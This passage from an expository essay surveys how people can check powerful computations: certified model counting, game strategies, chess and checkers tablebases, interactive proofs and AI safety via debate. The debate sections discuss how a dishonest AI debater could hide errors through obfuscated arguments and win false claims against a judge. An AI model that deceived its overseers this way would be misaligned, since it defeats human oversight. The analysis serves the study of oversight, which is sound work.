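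Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, call such a circuit a partitioned-operation graph. Their certificate format, CPOG, combines the circuit with a proof that it is equivalent to the formula. The two directions of that proof match the caterer's two claims:

- Every setting that makes the circuit true satisfies the formula, so the count is not too high. Fichte and Szeider check this by passing through the circuit from the bottom up. For the clause $(a\lor\lnot b\lor c)$, the left half of the circuit contains $c$, and the two parts of the right half contain $a$ and $\lnot b$, so the clause always holds.
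- Every solution of the formula makes the circuit true, so the count leaves nothing out. This requires a refutation of the claim that some setting satisfies the formula and makes the circuit false.

Given the circuit, checking the lower limit takes one pass per clause or batch of clauses, while checking the upper limit requires a SAT refutation, with all the difficulties described earlier.

Proving a count also requires stricter proof steps than proving that a formula is unsatisfiable. The formula $(a\lor c)$ has six solutions over three variables, and adding the clause $(b\lor\lnot c)$ leaves four. The DRAT format allows this step because it cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable, which is all a refutation requires. Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier certification method relied on DRAT in a way that would let a faulty program substitute the four-solution formula for the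 original without being detected.

Another format, MICE, is closer to how counting programs search. *On Proof Systems for #QBF* (2026) describes each line as a formula, a partial setting and the number of solutions that agree with that setting. In the example, one line would give six solutions with $c$ true, another four with $c$ false, and a third would add them. Fichte and Szeider cite a result that CPOG proofs can simulate MICE proofs and are exponentially shorter on some formulas. Bryant and colleagues report that MICE scales less well when many parts of a circuit share a piece, which can be proved once as a lemma in CPOG.

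Fichte and Szeider turn CPOG certificates into theorems in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. Some of their results are below. A *total dominating set* is a set of squares that includes a neighbour of every square on the board. Here, the board's opposite edges are joined.

| What they counted | Number | Separate counts | Time in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin squares of order 7 | $6.15\times10^{13}$ | 4 | 64 seconds |
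| Latin squares of order 8 | $1.09\times10^{20}$ | 737 | 90 hours |
| Total dominating sets, side 9 | $7.27\times10^{22}$ | 1 | 145 seconds |
| Total dominating sets, side 10 | $1.68\times10^{28}$ | 1 | 15 seconds |

The certificates for order 7 take up less than a gigabyte, and those for order 8 take up 7.9 TB. If each line is 50 bytes long and takes ten seconds to read, a person working 40 hours a week would need about 200,000 years to read the order 8 certificates.

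The last two rows show that a larger count can have an easier proof. If the board of side 10 is coloured like a chessboard, every neighbour of a black square is white, so the requirements on black squares depend only on which white squares are chosen, and vice versa. The formula therefore splits into two independent halves, and the count is the square of a number near $1.3\times10^{14}$. With side 9, some neighbours have the same colour where the edges meet, so the formula does not split this way.

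Symmetry also shortens the work. Reordering the columns of a Latin square, and then all rows but the first, puts its first row and first column in standard order. Each square in this standard form stands for $n!\,(n-1)!$ squares. For order 4, a person can find all four standard squares by hand in a few minutes, and the total is $4\times24\times6=576$. This is a witness for the exact count that a person can check, and it also explains the count. For order 8, the same argument reduces $1.09\times10^{20}$ squares to about 535 billion, which machines still have to count.

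On less tidy problems, certification works about half the time. Fichte and Szeider took 180 formulas from a 2022 counting competition and proved the counts of 96, the longest with 1,681 digits. The largest certificate was 33.9 GB. In all but one of the failures, the counter or the program that writes certificates stopped before there was a certificate to check. They also found that CPOG's unverified checker reported a wrong count on 7 of 91 certificates, because of an error that they fixed by changing one line.

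### Strategies as witnesses

In a game, the natural witness that a player can win is a winning strategy. In the game from the first section, where player one chooses $a$ and $c$ and wants the three-clause formula to be true, the strategy consists of one function for each of that player's variables:

$$a=\text{false},\qquad c=b.$$

Logicians call these *Skolem functions*. Each may depend only on the opponent's earlier choices. A reader can check the strategy by substituting the functions into the formula. The first two clauses then each contain both $b$ and $\lnot b$, and the third contains $\lnot a$, which is true, so all three clauses hold whatever player two does.

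That check was easy because the formula is tiny. In general, a strategy beats every opponent only if no sequence of opposing moves defeats it. Checking this from the strategy alone is coNP-complete in the worst case, so the strategy needs to come with a refutation, which proves that no such sequence exists.

The functions can also be very long. A table for a reply that depends on 20 earlier yes-or-no choices has about a million entries. A rule like "copy the last choice" avoids the table, but there is good reason to think that many games have no such rule. If a small circuit could compute a winning strategy for every winnable game of this kind, then "player one can win" would mean that some small circuit wins against all opposing moves. That claim is on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so all of PSPACE would fall to that level and the hierarchy would collapse.

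Another way to deal with an opponent's choices is to copy the formula once for every combination of them. *On Proof Systems for #QBF* shows that counting proofs that begin this way are exponentially large in the number of the opponent's variables. Leaving out copies does not help, because a formula with fewer clauses may have more solutions, so its count is only an upper limit. The paper proposes a system, Q-MICE, that deals with the opponent's variables during the proof instead of all at the start, which can keep the proof short when the count is simple.

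A person can sometimes prove who wins a game without knowing a winning strategy. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex can't end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. Suppose it were the second player. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second, because an extra stone never does harm. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must have the winning strategy. This argument fits in a paragraph and works on a board of any size, but it doesn't show the first player where to play, and it applies only to the empty board. Stefan Reisch proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from an arbitrary Hex position is PSPACE-complete.

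### Checkers

No argument like that exists for checkers, which has about $5\times10^{20}$ positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues showed by computation in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that perfect play leads to a draw. Their witness is a pair of strategies that never lose, one for each colour.

A strategy must answer every move the opponent could make, but it needs only one move for each of its own player's turns, which roughly halves the exponent in the number of positions. A plain search of the game would still cover about $10^{21}$ positions, even on assumptions that Schaeffer and colleagues call unreasonably optimistic. They reduced this to about $10^{14}$ by working from both ends. Starting from positions with one piece and adding pieces one at a time, they computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Forward searches then only had to reach one of these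 positions, which happens quickly because players must capture when they can.

The endgame results take up 237 GB. The full strategy would have needed many tens of terabytes, more than the team could store, so they kept only the top of the tree. When a line of play goes past the stored part, a program recomputes the rest in about two minutes. After pruning, the top of the tree has about 3.3 million positions. A person could read them all in a little over four years of 40-hour weeks, but the result for each position comes from a search of roughly ten million others.

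Schaeffer and colleagues checked their results for consistency, and others independently verified some of the computations. Schaeffer's team also argues that an error 40 moves deep would be very unlikely to change the final result. Grandmasters had expected a draw for decades. These are sensible reasons for confidence, but they are weaker than a certificate in which every step is checked.

### Long wins in chess

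Programs have solved chess only for endings with few pieces. They work backwards from checkmate to find the value of every position with a given set of pieces, and record the values in *tablebases*. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives some of the longest wins, ignoring the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Two knights can need 115 moves to beat a pawn. The longest win with six pieces on the board takes 262 moves, and with seven there is a forced mate in 549. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky has worked through many of the endings with eight pieces. The longest win he reported in 2022 takes 584 moves to reach checkmate or a won ending with seven pieces.

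A person can play through a mate in 549 in about three hours at ten seconds a move, but this shows only what happens against one defence. Showing that the win is forced requires following every defence, and the natural witness for that is the table. The seven-piece tables first took up 140 TB, and a better format later reduced them to about 18 TB. The online chess site Lichess has since published tables for some eight-piece endings. According to Lichess' *Op1*, they take up 63 TiB and cover 1.3% of the roughly $3.8\times10^{16}$ eight-piece positions.

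A program can check a table of this kind one position at a time if the table gives the number of moves each win takes. If White is to move and wins in 50 moves, some move must lead to a position from which every reply leaves a win in 49 or fewer. A table that lists only wins, losses and draws cannot be checked this way, because a player could move forever between positions listed as wins without ever winning. The checkers databases list only these results, so confirming one of their wins takes further search.

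Tables also settle positions that people have argued over for years. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that would have drawn, a bishop move into the corner. People took about thirty years to establish this convincingly, and the new Lichess tables confirm it at once. The tables give the value of every move, which is enough to choose the right one, but the player still has to work out why the others lose.

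Some long wins have an explanation that people can learn. The Russian theorist Alexey Troitsky analysed the ending of two knights against a pawn by hand, long before computers could check his analysis. ChessBase reports that the tables later confirmed much of it.

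## Can questioning a machine replace a short witness?

A written strategy needs a reply to every line of play, but a reader who can question the machine needs answers only to the questions she asks. A few questions may be enough if the machine cannot predict them. In 1985 László Babai and, separately, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff turned this idea into the *interactive proof*, in which a verifier asks an untrusted prover random questions and ends up convinced with high probability.

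Suppose the caterer has two diagrams of who has quarrelled with whom, and claims that no renaming of the guests turns one into the other. No known kind of short witness works for every claim like this. But the host can pick one diagram by a secret coin toss, scramble the names and ask the caterer which diagram it was. If the claim is false, the scrambled copy could have come from either diagram, so the caterer can only guess, and he will be right half the time. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

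Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992) proved in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* that such exchanges can confirm any exact count of solutions, even though a list of solutions doesn't prove that none are missing. By Toda's theorem, the exchanges therefore also work for every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, whereas researchers had generally thought they reached little further than NP.

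### Three questions about four solutions

The formula $(x_1\lor x_2)\land(\lnot x_1\lor x_3)$ has four solutions. To prove this by questioning, both sides first turn the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The first clause becomes $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, the second becomes $1-x_1+x_1x_3$, and "and" becomes multiplication:

$$P(x_1,x_2,x_3)=(x_1+x_2-x_1x_2)(1-x_1+x_1x_3).$$

$P$ is 1 at every solution and 0 at the other settings, so the number of solutions is the sum of its values at the eight settings. $P$ also has values at points like $(5,7,2)$, which aren't true/false settings, and the verifier uses these values to catch lies. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 101. The prime has to be larger than the number of settings, or a false count could leave the same remainder as the true one.

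The exchange is called the *sum-check protocol*, and this version follows Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*. In each round the prover sends a polynomial in one variable $X$, which stands for the next variable of the formula. To compute it, the prover sets the earlier variables to the values the verifier has chosen and sums $P$ over 0 and 1 for each later variable. In the first round this gives $(X+1)(2-X)$, because the first factor of $P$ sums to $X+1$ over $x_2$ and the second sums to $2-X$ over $x_3$. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 of the polynomial it receives add up to the current claim. It then picks a random number, the *challenge*, and the polynomial's value at that number becomes the next claim.

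| Round | Message | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(X+1)(2-X)$ | $2+2=4$ | 5 | $-18$ |
| 2 | $12X-15$ | $-15-3=-18$ | 7 | $69$ |
| 3 | $92-115X$ | $92-23=69$ | 2 | $-138$ |

After the last round no variables are left to sum over, so the verifier can itself calculate the polynomial's value: $P(5,7,2)=(5+7-35)(1-5+10)=-23\cdot6=-138$. This matches, so the verifier accepts.

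Now suppose the prover claims five solutions. The true first message's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as $(X+1)(2-X)+X$, whose values there are 2 and 3. At the challenge 5 this gives $-13$ instead of $-18$, so the prover's new claim is also false. If the prover keeps adding a multiple of $X$ to pass each check, the amount by which its claim exceeds the true value grows from 1 to 5, then to 35 and finally to 70. The last claim is $-68$, but the verifier calculates $-138$ and rejects, because the difference of 70 is not a multiple of 101.

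The prover gets away with it only if some challenge falls where the false message and the true one agree. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. The first message has degree 2, because $x_1$ is in both clauses, and the other two have degree 1. The chance of error is therefore at most

$$\frac{2}{101}+\frac{1}{101}+\frac{1}{101}=\frac{4}{101},$$

or about 4%. Five exchanges with fresh challenges bring it below one in ten million.

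For a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-entry clauses, the prover sends about 1,300 numbers. The prime has 31 digits, and the chance of error is less than one in $10^{27}$. A program would do the verifier's part in an instant. By hand, it takes about 2,400 multiplications of 31-digit numbers. At ten seconds per single-digit product, that is about 160 forty-hour weeks, not counting the divisions. If the verifier picks a random six-digit prime after hearing the count, the work drops to about six weeks, but the upper bound on the chance of error rises to about 1.2%.

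### From counts to games

Lund and colleagues originally worked with the permanent, which for a table of guests and dishes counts the ways to serve every guest a different dish. The prover breaks a claim about a large table's permanent into claims about smaller tables, each with one row and one column removed. The verifier then merges these claims two at a time. If $C$ and $D$ are two of the smaller tables, $\operatorname{per}(C+x(D-C))$ is a polynomial in $x$ that equals $\operatorname{per}(C)$ at 0 and $\operatorname{per}(D)$ at 1. The prover states the polynomial, the verifier picks a random $x$, and one claim about a new table replaces the two old ones. If either old claim was false, the new one almost certainly is too. For ten guests, the total chance of error is below $10^3/10!$, or about 0.03%.

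Adi Shamir then extended the method to all of PSPACE. In a formula game, "there is a move" becomes a sum over 0 and 1, and "for all replies" becomes a product. Player one can win exactly when the resulting number is not zero. But each product can double the degree, so after 50 replies the messages could have degree $2^{50}$. Shamir kept the degree low with dummy variables. Alexander Shen later found a simpler way. Because $0^2=0$ and $1^2=1$, the prover can replace any power of a variable with the variable itself without changing the values at 0 and 1, and an extra round confirms each replacement.

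Researchers already knew that exchanges with one prover cannot go beyond PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory can go through all possible exchanges and work out how well the best prover would do. So the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, written IP = PSPACE. The number of rounds has to grow with the size of the question, because a fixed number would collapse the hierarchy, as the previous section explained.

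### What the prover has to be able to do

The theory limits the verifier's computing power but not the prover's. In the sum-check protocol, an honest prover has to sum over every setting of the remaining variables, even if the claim is only that a formula has no solution. Lund and colleagues left open whether a prover that can only solve SAT could convince a verifier of such a claim. The solver that refuted the discrepancy formula in 800 seconds could not serve directly as the prover, because its first message would require a sum over $2^{11,846}$ settings.

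A machine that already has a long witness can also convince a verifier without sending all of it. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, trace this method to work by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali. The prover rewrites the witness in a redundant form, in which any error would show up in many places, and commits to it by sending a short fingerprint. The verifier then asks to see a few random places. In principle, a machine could show that it has an 850 MB refutation that the checker would accept, while sending only a tiny part of it. Such proofs are reliable only if the prover has limited computing power, since a stronger one could forge the fingerprint. Chen and colleagues write that proofs in this family are already widely used. *iSMC* (2026) brings the interactive kind to a symbolic model checker, a program that verifies designs such as circuits by working with compressed descriptions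 of huge sets of states.

### Written proofs for a reader who tosses coins

An exchange convinces only the person who chose the questions, because later readers can't rule out that the two sides agreed on them beforehand. The *Fiat–Shamir heuristic* deals with this by computing each question from the text so far with a scrambling function, so the prover can write out the whole exchange alone. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes the result as dependent on computational hardness. A dishonest prover can try one opening message after another until the questions suit it, and with an error of 4/101 it would need only about 25 tries.

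*Strong ETH Breaks With Merlin and Arthur* (Williams, 2016) gives written proofs of exact counts that need no such assumption. The reader makes her random choices after the author finishes writing, so the author cannot adapt to them. For the small formula, the whole proof could be the first message, $(X+1)(2-X)$. A reader who picks $X=5$ computes the remaining sum over the four settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$ herself and gets $-20+5-4+1=-18$. The message also equals $-18$ at $X=5$, so she adds its values at 0 and 1 and accepts the count of 4.

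With 40 variables, there are $2^{40}$ settings, or about 1.1 trillion. Williams numbers the $2^{20}$ settings of the first 20 variables and uses a single variable $X$ to stand for the setting's number. The proof is one polynomial in $X$ whose value at each number is how many settings of the other 20 variables complete a solution. The reader tests the polynomial at one random $X$ by summing over the $2^{20}$ settings of those other variables, then adds up its values at the $2^{20}$ numbers to count the solutions. Each step takes about a million operations, times a factor that depends on the formula's size. With $n$ variables, the proof's length and the checking time are about $2^{n/2}$.

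That extra factor matters for a person. If the formula has 160 clauses, the polynomial can have some 250 million coefficients, which would take over 330 years to read at ten seconds each. Williams also showed how rounds of questioning shorten the proof:

| Rounds | Length | For $n=40$, without the extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (written proof) | $2^{n/2}$ | 1,048,576 |
| 3 | $2^{n/4}$ | 1,024 |
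| 7 | $2^{n/8}$ | 32 |
| 40 (sum-check) | polynomial in $n$ | a few numbers per round |

For formula games, he gives a three-round exchange of length about $2^{2n/3}$, or 107 million for 40 variables.

Williams refuted the conjecture that proofs for readers who toss coins cannot do much better than going through all $2^n$ settings. The matching conjecture for readers who toss no coins has not been refuted. If it is true, a few coin tosses make the refutations needed in the worst case far shorter.

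### When the solver is the witness

The guarantee against false claims covers every possible prover, including a program that the verifier runs on her own computer. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan used the term *program checker* for a procedure that tests a program's answer by questioning the program. Lund and colleagues built one for the permanent. It runs the program on the verifier's questions and reports either that the program's answer for a given table is right or that the program is wrong about some table, possibly a different one.

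Babai and colleagues drew a striking consequence. Suppose every PSPACE problem has small circuits, meaning that for each question size there is a fixed network of logic gates, of polynomial size, that gives all the right answers. Then PSPACE equals MA, the class of problems whose yes-answers have polynomial-length written witnesses for a coin-tossing reader. Lund and colleagues describe such witnesses as "publishable proofs". The argument takes three steps:

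1. A machine with polynomial memory can work out the honest prover's answers in Shamir's exchange, so by assumption a small circuit can produce them.
2. The witness is that circuit, written out gate by gate.
3. The verifier goes through the exchange with the circuit in the prover's place. If the claim is false, no circuit gets through except by luck.

Few researchers expect the assumption to hold, because it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its second level. But the theorem rules out a situation people might worry about, in which a compact machine solves every PSPACE question of some size and nobody can check its answers.

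A trained neural network with fixed weights is a circuit, so the theorem applies to it. If a model of manageable size could decide every formula game, its file of weights would be a witness for each of its answers. The verifier would not need information about how the model was trained or what any weight does. A program could use the file as a witness, but a person could not read it, because a billion weights at ten seconds each would take over 1,300 years of 40-hour weeks.

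To confirm who wins one game, the theorem's verifier must ask the model for values of polynomials at random points modulo a prime. She can translate these questions into other formula games, but those are larger and look nothing like games that people play. A model trained on ordinary positions could answer the first question correctly and fail on all the rest, so a chess engine is not a witness for its own evaluations. Occasional errors do less harm, because the interpolation that recovers a permanent from random tables also works here. Babai and colleagues show how to correct a program that gives the right value of such a polynomial for most points.

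### Models trained to prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, trained models to answer a question and then convince a fixed, hand-written verifier that the answer is correct. They call a model *self-proving* to the degree that it succeeds on questions from a given source. This describes the model's success on typical questions, but the verifier's protection against wrong answers holds for every question and every model.

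Amit and colleagues used the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000 as their test task. For 84 and 30, the model should output 6 and the pair $-1$ and 3, because $-1\cdot84+3\cdot30=6$. The verifier checks that this equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

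| Training | Right answer | Right answer with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and steps of the calculation | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For the last row, the training text included the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, which produces the pair. The model also proved answers for numbers that needed more steps than that text included.

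Every accepted answer is right, because no false proof passes this check. A user can conclude much less from a rejection. The model in the second row failed to prove 39.7% of its answers, but only 1.2% were wrong. Even for the best model, about two thirds of the unproved answers were correct.

In the experiment, the verifier receives one message and asks no questions, so the proof is an ordinary witness for a problem that already has a fast algorithm. The definition covers any PSPACE problem, but 96% on this task doesn't show how well a model would do as a sum-check prover. Each task also needs its own model, and someone has to write a verifier for the task.

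Amit and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, puts their reward method into practice. The reward often comes from comparing the output with a known answer, which a user with a new question does not have. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) replaces the hand-written verifier with a trained one. This could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but a trained verifier may be wrong, so it lacks the guarantee that made accepted answers trustworthy. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who reviews a model's answer and sometimes makes mistakes, whereas the classical theory assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly.

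### Convinced without knowing why

The greatest-common-divisor proof is short, easy to check and informative, since it shows why no larger divisor exists. Sum-check is also short and easy to check, at least for a reader with a computer, but it is not informative in this way. After the exchange about the small formula, the verifier knows that it has four solutions, two of them with $x_1$ true, but she still cannot name one. The numbers $-18$, 69 and $-138$ depended on her random choices.

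A *zero-knowledge* proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true and gives her no other information. Lund and colleagues note that every PSPACE problem has such a proof if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptography already assumes. So a machine could convince people of all its answers about games and counts without helping them understand any of those answers. Interactive proofs are good evidence that people can check powerful machines, but they don't support Selman and colleagues' hypothesis that people can go on understanding them.

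### Questions without a formula

The verifier can turn a question into a polynomial only if the question can be stated exactly. "Is this contract sound?" can't be, because the answer depends on human judgement. Theorists model such judgement as an *oracle*, a source of answers whose workings nobody can write down. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof with a single prover works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on all the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one. Most researchers have responded by adding a second, competing prover, but Chen and colleagues look for cases where one is enough.

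They found one in *robust* computations, whose result stays the same if a small share of the oracle's answers change. Suppose a machine predicts how an expert would judge each of 10,000 passages and derives an overall rating from these judgements. The rating would change only if more than 1% of the judgements changed. The prover commits to all 10,000 judgements and uses an interactive proof to show that the rating follows from them. The verifier then asks the expert to judge a random sample of the passages. If more than 1% of the prover's judgements are false, a sample of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If fewer are false, the rating is still right. Chen and colleagues use *interactive proofs of proximity*, in which the verifier reads only a small part of a long input and may accept an input that is nearly right. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*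 (2026) applies the same tool to the evaluation of AI models.

In the other case, the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial, and one query is enough. This can work for a database, which has a polynomial version, but not for an expert, who can't be asked to judge a point halfway between two contracts.

Robustness is a strong condition, and the opening example in *How to Avoid Debate* does not meet it, because every passage of a contract has to be correct and one bad passage changes the verdict. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But with five people for each of 10,000 passages, three changed answers out of 50,000 could still reverse the verdict. The number of judgements the verifier needs is roughly one divided by the share of answers that can reverse the verdict. Here that is nearly 17,000, more than the 10,000 needed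 to have one person judge every passage.

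## Can two competing machines narrow a long argument to one step a person can judge?

A single prover can confirm who wins a formula game, but only after both sides turn the formula into a polynomial, and nobody can turn human judgement into a polynomial. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second machine that gains whenever the first one loses. Both machines answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and decides who wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether this is true for any particular kind of question.

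"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two machines, Alice and Bob, are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. They never discuss the beaches or the weather. If Alice switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because she would be admitting that Bali beats Alaska. The possible points and replies form a tree far too large to show anyone, but the debate follows only one path through it. If both machines always choose their best reply, the end of that path shows which of them is right.

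### Playing out a formula

In the game from the first section, two players take turns setting $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and player one wants this formula to be true:

$$(a \lor \lnot b \lor c) \land (b \lor \lnot c \lor d) \land (\lnot a \lor c \lor \lnot d)$$

Alice claims that player one can win, Bob denies it, and they settle the matter by playing. Alice follows the winning strategy described earlier. The judge receives four values and checks three clauses.

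Now suppose player one has to choose both $a$ and $c$ before player two chooses anything. Alice's claim becomes false, and Bob can answer every opening:

| Alice's $a$ | Alice's $c$ | Bob's reply | Clause that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| either | true | $b$ and $d$ false | second |
| true | false | $d$ true | third |
| false | false | $b$ true | first |

The judge does the same work in both games. Every PSPACE problem translates into a formula game of polynomial length, so if both players play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can correctly answer any question in PSPACE. If only Alice speaks, the judge can answer NP questions. Each further turn adds a switch between "there is" and "for all", which lets the judge answer questions one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

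Interactive proofs with one prover also reach exactly PSPACE, but they protect the verifier against every prover, while debate protects the judge only if the honest side plays well. In the second game, suppose Alice opens with $a$ true and $c$ false, and Bob carelessly replies with $b$ true and $d$ false. All three clauses hold, so the false claim wins. Because a false claim can win a debate, the record of a won debate is not a witness.

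### A million steps and twenty choices

A computation of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, steps, each turning one short state into the next, would take a person about 73 forty-hour weeks to check at ten seconds a step. Irving and colleagues describe a faster way to check computations that involve no chance. Alice states the final result and the state at the halfway point. If the result is false, one half must start from a true state and end in a false one. This is the first half if Alice's midpoint is false and the second if it is true. Bob names that half, Alice states its midpoint, and they continue. After 20 halvings, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

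The same method can check a count of solutions. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, Alice states how many solutions there are, how many of them make the first variable true, and how many make it false. Bob points to a false count, Alice splits it by the next variable, and after 100 rounds they disagree about a single setting of all the variables. The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up to the count it was split from, then tests that setting on the formula. At ten seconds for each digit or clause, this takes between five and six hours by hand, compared with about 160 weeks for the sum-check protocol on a formula of the same size. It is faster because the judge relies on Bob to find the errors.

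The judge can read even less if Alice writes down every intermediate value and Bob points to one that does not follow from the values before it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues analyze this method for circuits in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). With $2^{20}$ logic gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. They prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading $O(\log n)$ bits, where $n$ is the question's length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus one polynomial-length hint for each question length. Their theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power.

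After such a debate, the judge has checked only one of the 1,048,576 steps. She has reason to trust the others because Bob, who wanted to win, could have attacked any of them and chose this one. That reason won't convince someone who doubts that Bob was competent or trying to win. The judge also doesn't learn why the result is true, although in a debate like the one about Bali, the path may at least end at the consideration that matters most.

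### When neither side can find the faulty step

The halving method assumes that Bob can tell which half is wrong. If Bob has limited computing power, he may know that Alice's conclusion is false without being able to say where her argument fails. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with factoring. Alice claims that a large number is prime, splits the possible factors into intervals and says that none contains a factor. A fast test shows both machines that the number is composite, so one of her statements must be false, but finding which one may be as hard as factoring the number.

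Édouard Lucas showed in 1876 that $2^{67}-1$ is composite, but his method did not give a factor. Frank Nelson Cole published the two factors in 1903. Between those years, anyone who disputed a list of intervals said to contain no factor would have had to guess which interval to challenge.

If one of $2^{20}$ steps is faulty and Bob guesses at every halving, he finds it about once in a million debates. The judge cannot learn much from his failure, because Bob also finds no fault when Alice is right. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob finds nothing, training rewards her for hiding errors, but if the judge sides with Bob, correct arguments lose too. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only by giving Bob unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation also arose in practice, in Barnes's experiments. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in its research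 agenda that, in theory, we should therefore not expect debate to converge even to approximate honesty.

### Writing the whole argument out

The first reply was *doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In this version, Alice has to write out her complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob can then go through all of it with about as much computing power as Alice used, and a person need only judge the step he disputes. The side with the correct answer has the larger expected payoff even when its strategy has to run within a time limit.

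This blocks the factoring trick. Alice cannot write out a check of every possible factor of a 600-digit number. If she offers a Pratt-style witness instead, Bob can recompute the powers and find the mistake.

The method assumes that a complete argument exists and is short enough for a machine to write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that for a large piece of software, Alice would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. The original proposal was attractive because the debaters could skip nearly all of this work.

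### Odds instead of objections

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol in the 2025 paper, lets the debaters skip steps again but no longer requires Bob to find the fault. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, her reward is proportional to his error. The debate then continues on that subclaim, and a person judges only the final subclaim.

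Suppose Alice offers 20 subclaims that must all be true for her main claim to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither machine can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so he rejects her main claim while giving each subclaim a 95% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, and if it is, Bob's estimate is off by only five percentage points, so she gains very little.

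Unfortunately, a dishonest Bob can give the same odds when all 20 subclaims are true. He is then completely wrong about the main claim but still off by only five points on each subclaim. The protocol cannot tell the two situations apart, so it rejects Alice's argument in both. To win, an honest Alice needs an argument that is *$\rho$-stable*. This means that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, then however the errors coincide,

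$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}]\le\rho\,\varepsilon.$$

An argument that needs all 20 subclaims has $\rho=20$. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can have a much lower $\rho$. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. At least 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to change the result, so $\rho=66/17$, or about 3.9.

If Alice has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim in it, she can get an expected reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels. For any strategy she uses, Bob has one that limits her average reward to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. Training for reward therefore favours correct answers. An unstable argument stops an honest Alice from winning, but it doesn't help a dishonest one.

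The theorem applies only to averages over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a false answer to some of them. The bound on Bob's size contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split, and this is already about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its method of constructing him requires the true answers. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the paper's earlier definition of stability.

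### How many judgements a fragile argument needs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes most of these weaknesses. Alice now states an answer to every subclaim. Bob calculates $\rho$, the sensitivity of her conclusion to errors in those answers, and wins at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues there. He doesn't need to know which answers are false. In the example with 66 papers, if the main claim is false then at least 17 of the 66 answers are false, so a random pick finds one at least a quarter of the time.

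For every question, Bob exposes a false claim over $d$ levels with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. Honest play is the best strategy for each side, whatever the other does. The table shows $\rho^d$ for five levels with 99 papers or other subclaims at each split.

| What the conclusion needs | $\rho$ | $\rho^5$ |
|---|---|---|
| All 99 subclaims true | 99 | 9.5 billion |
| A majority, and 50 are true | 50 | 313 million |
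| A majority, and 66 are true | 3.9 | 880 |

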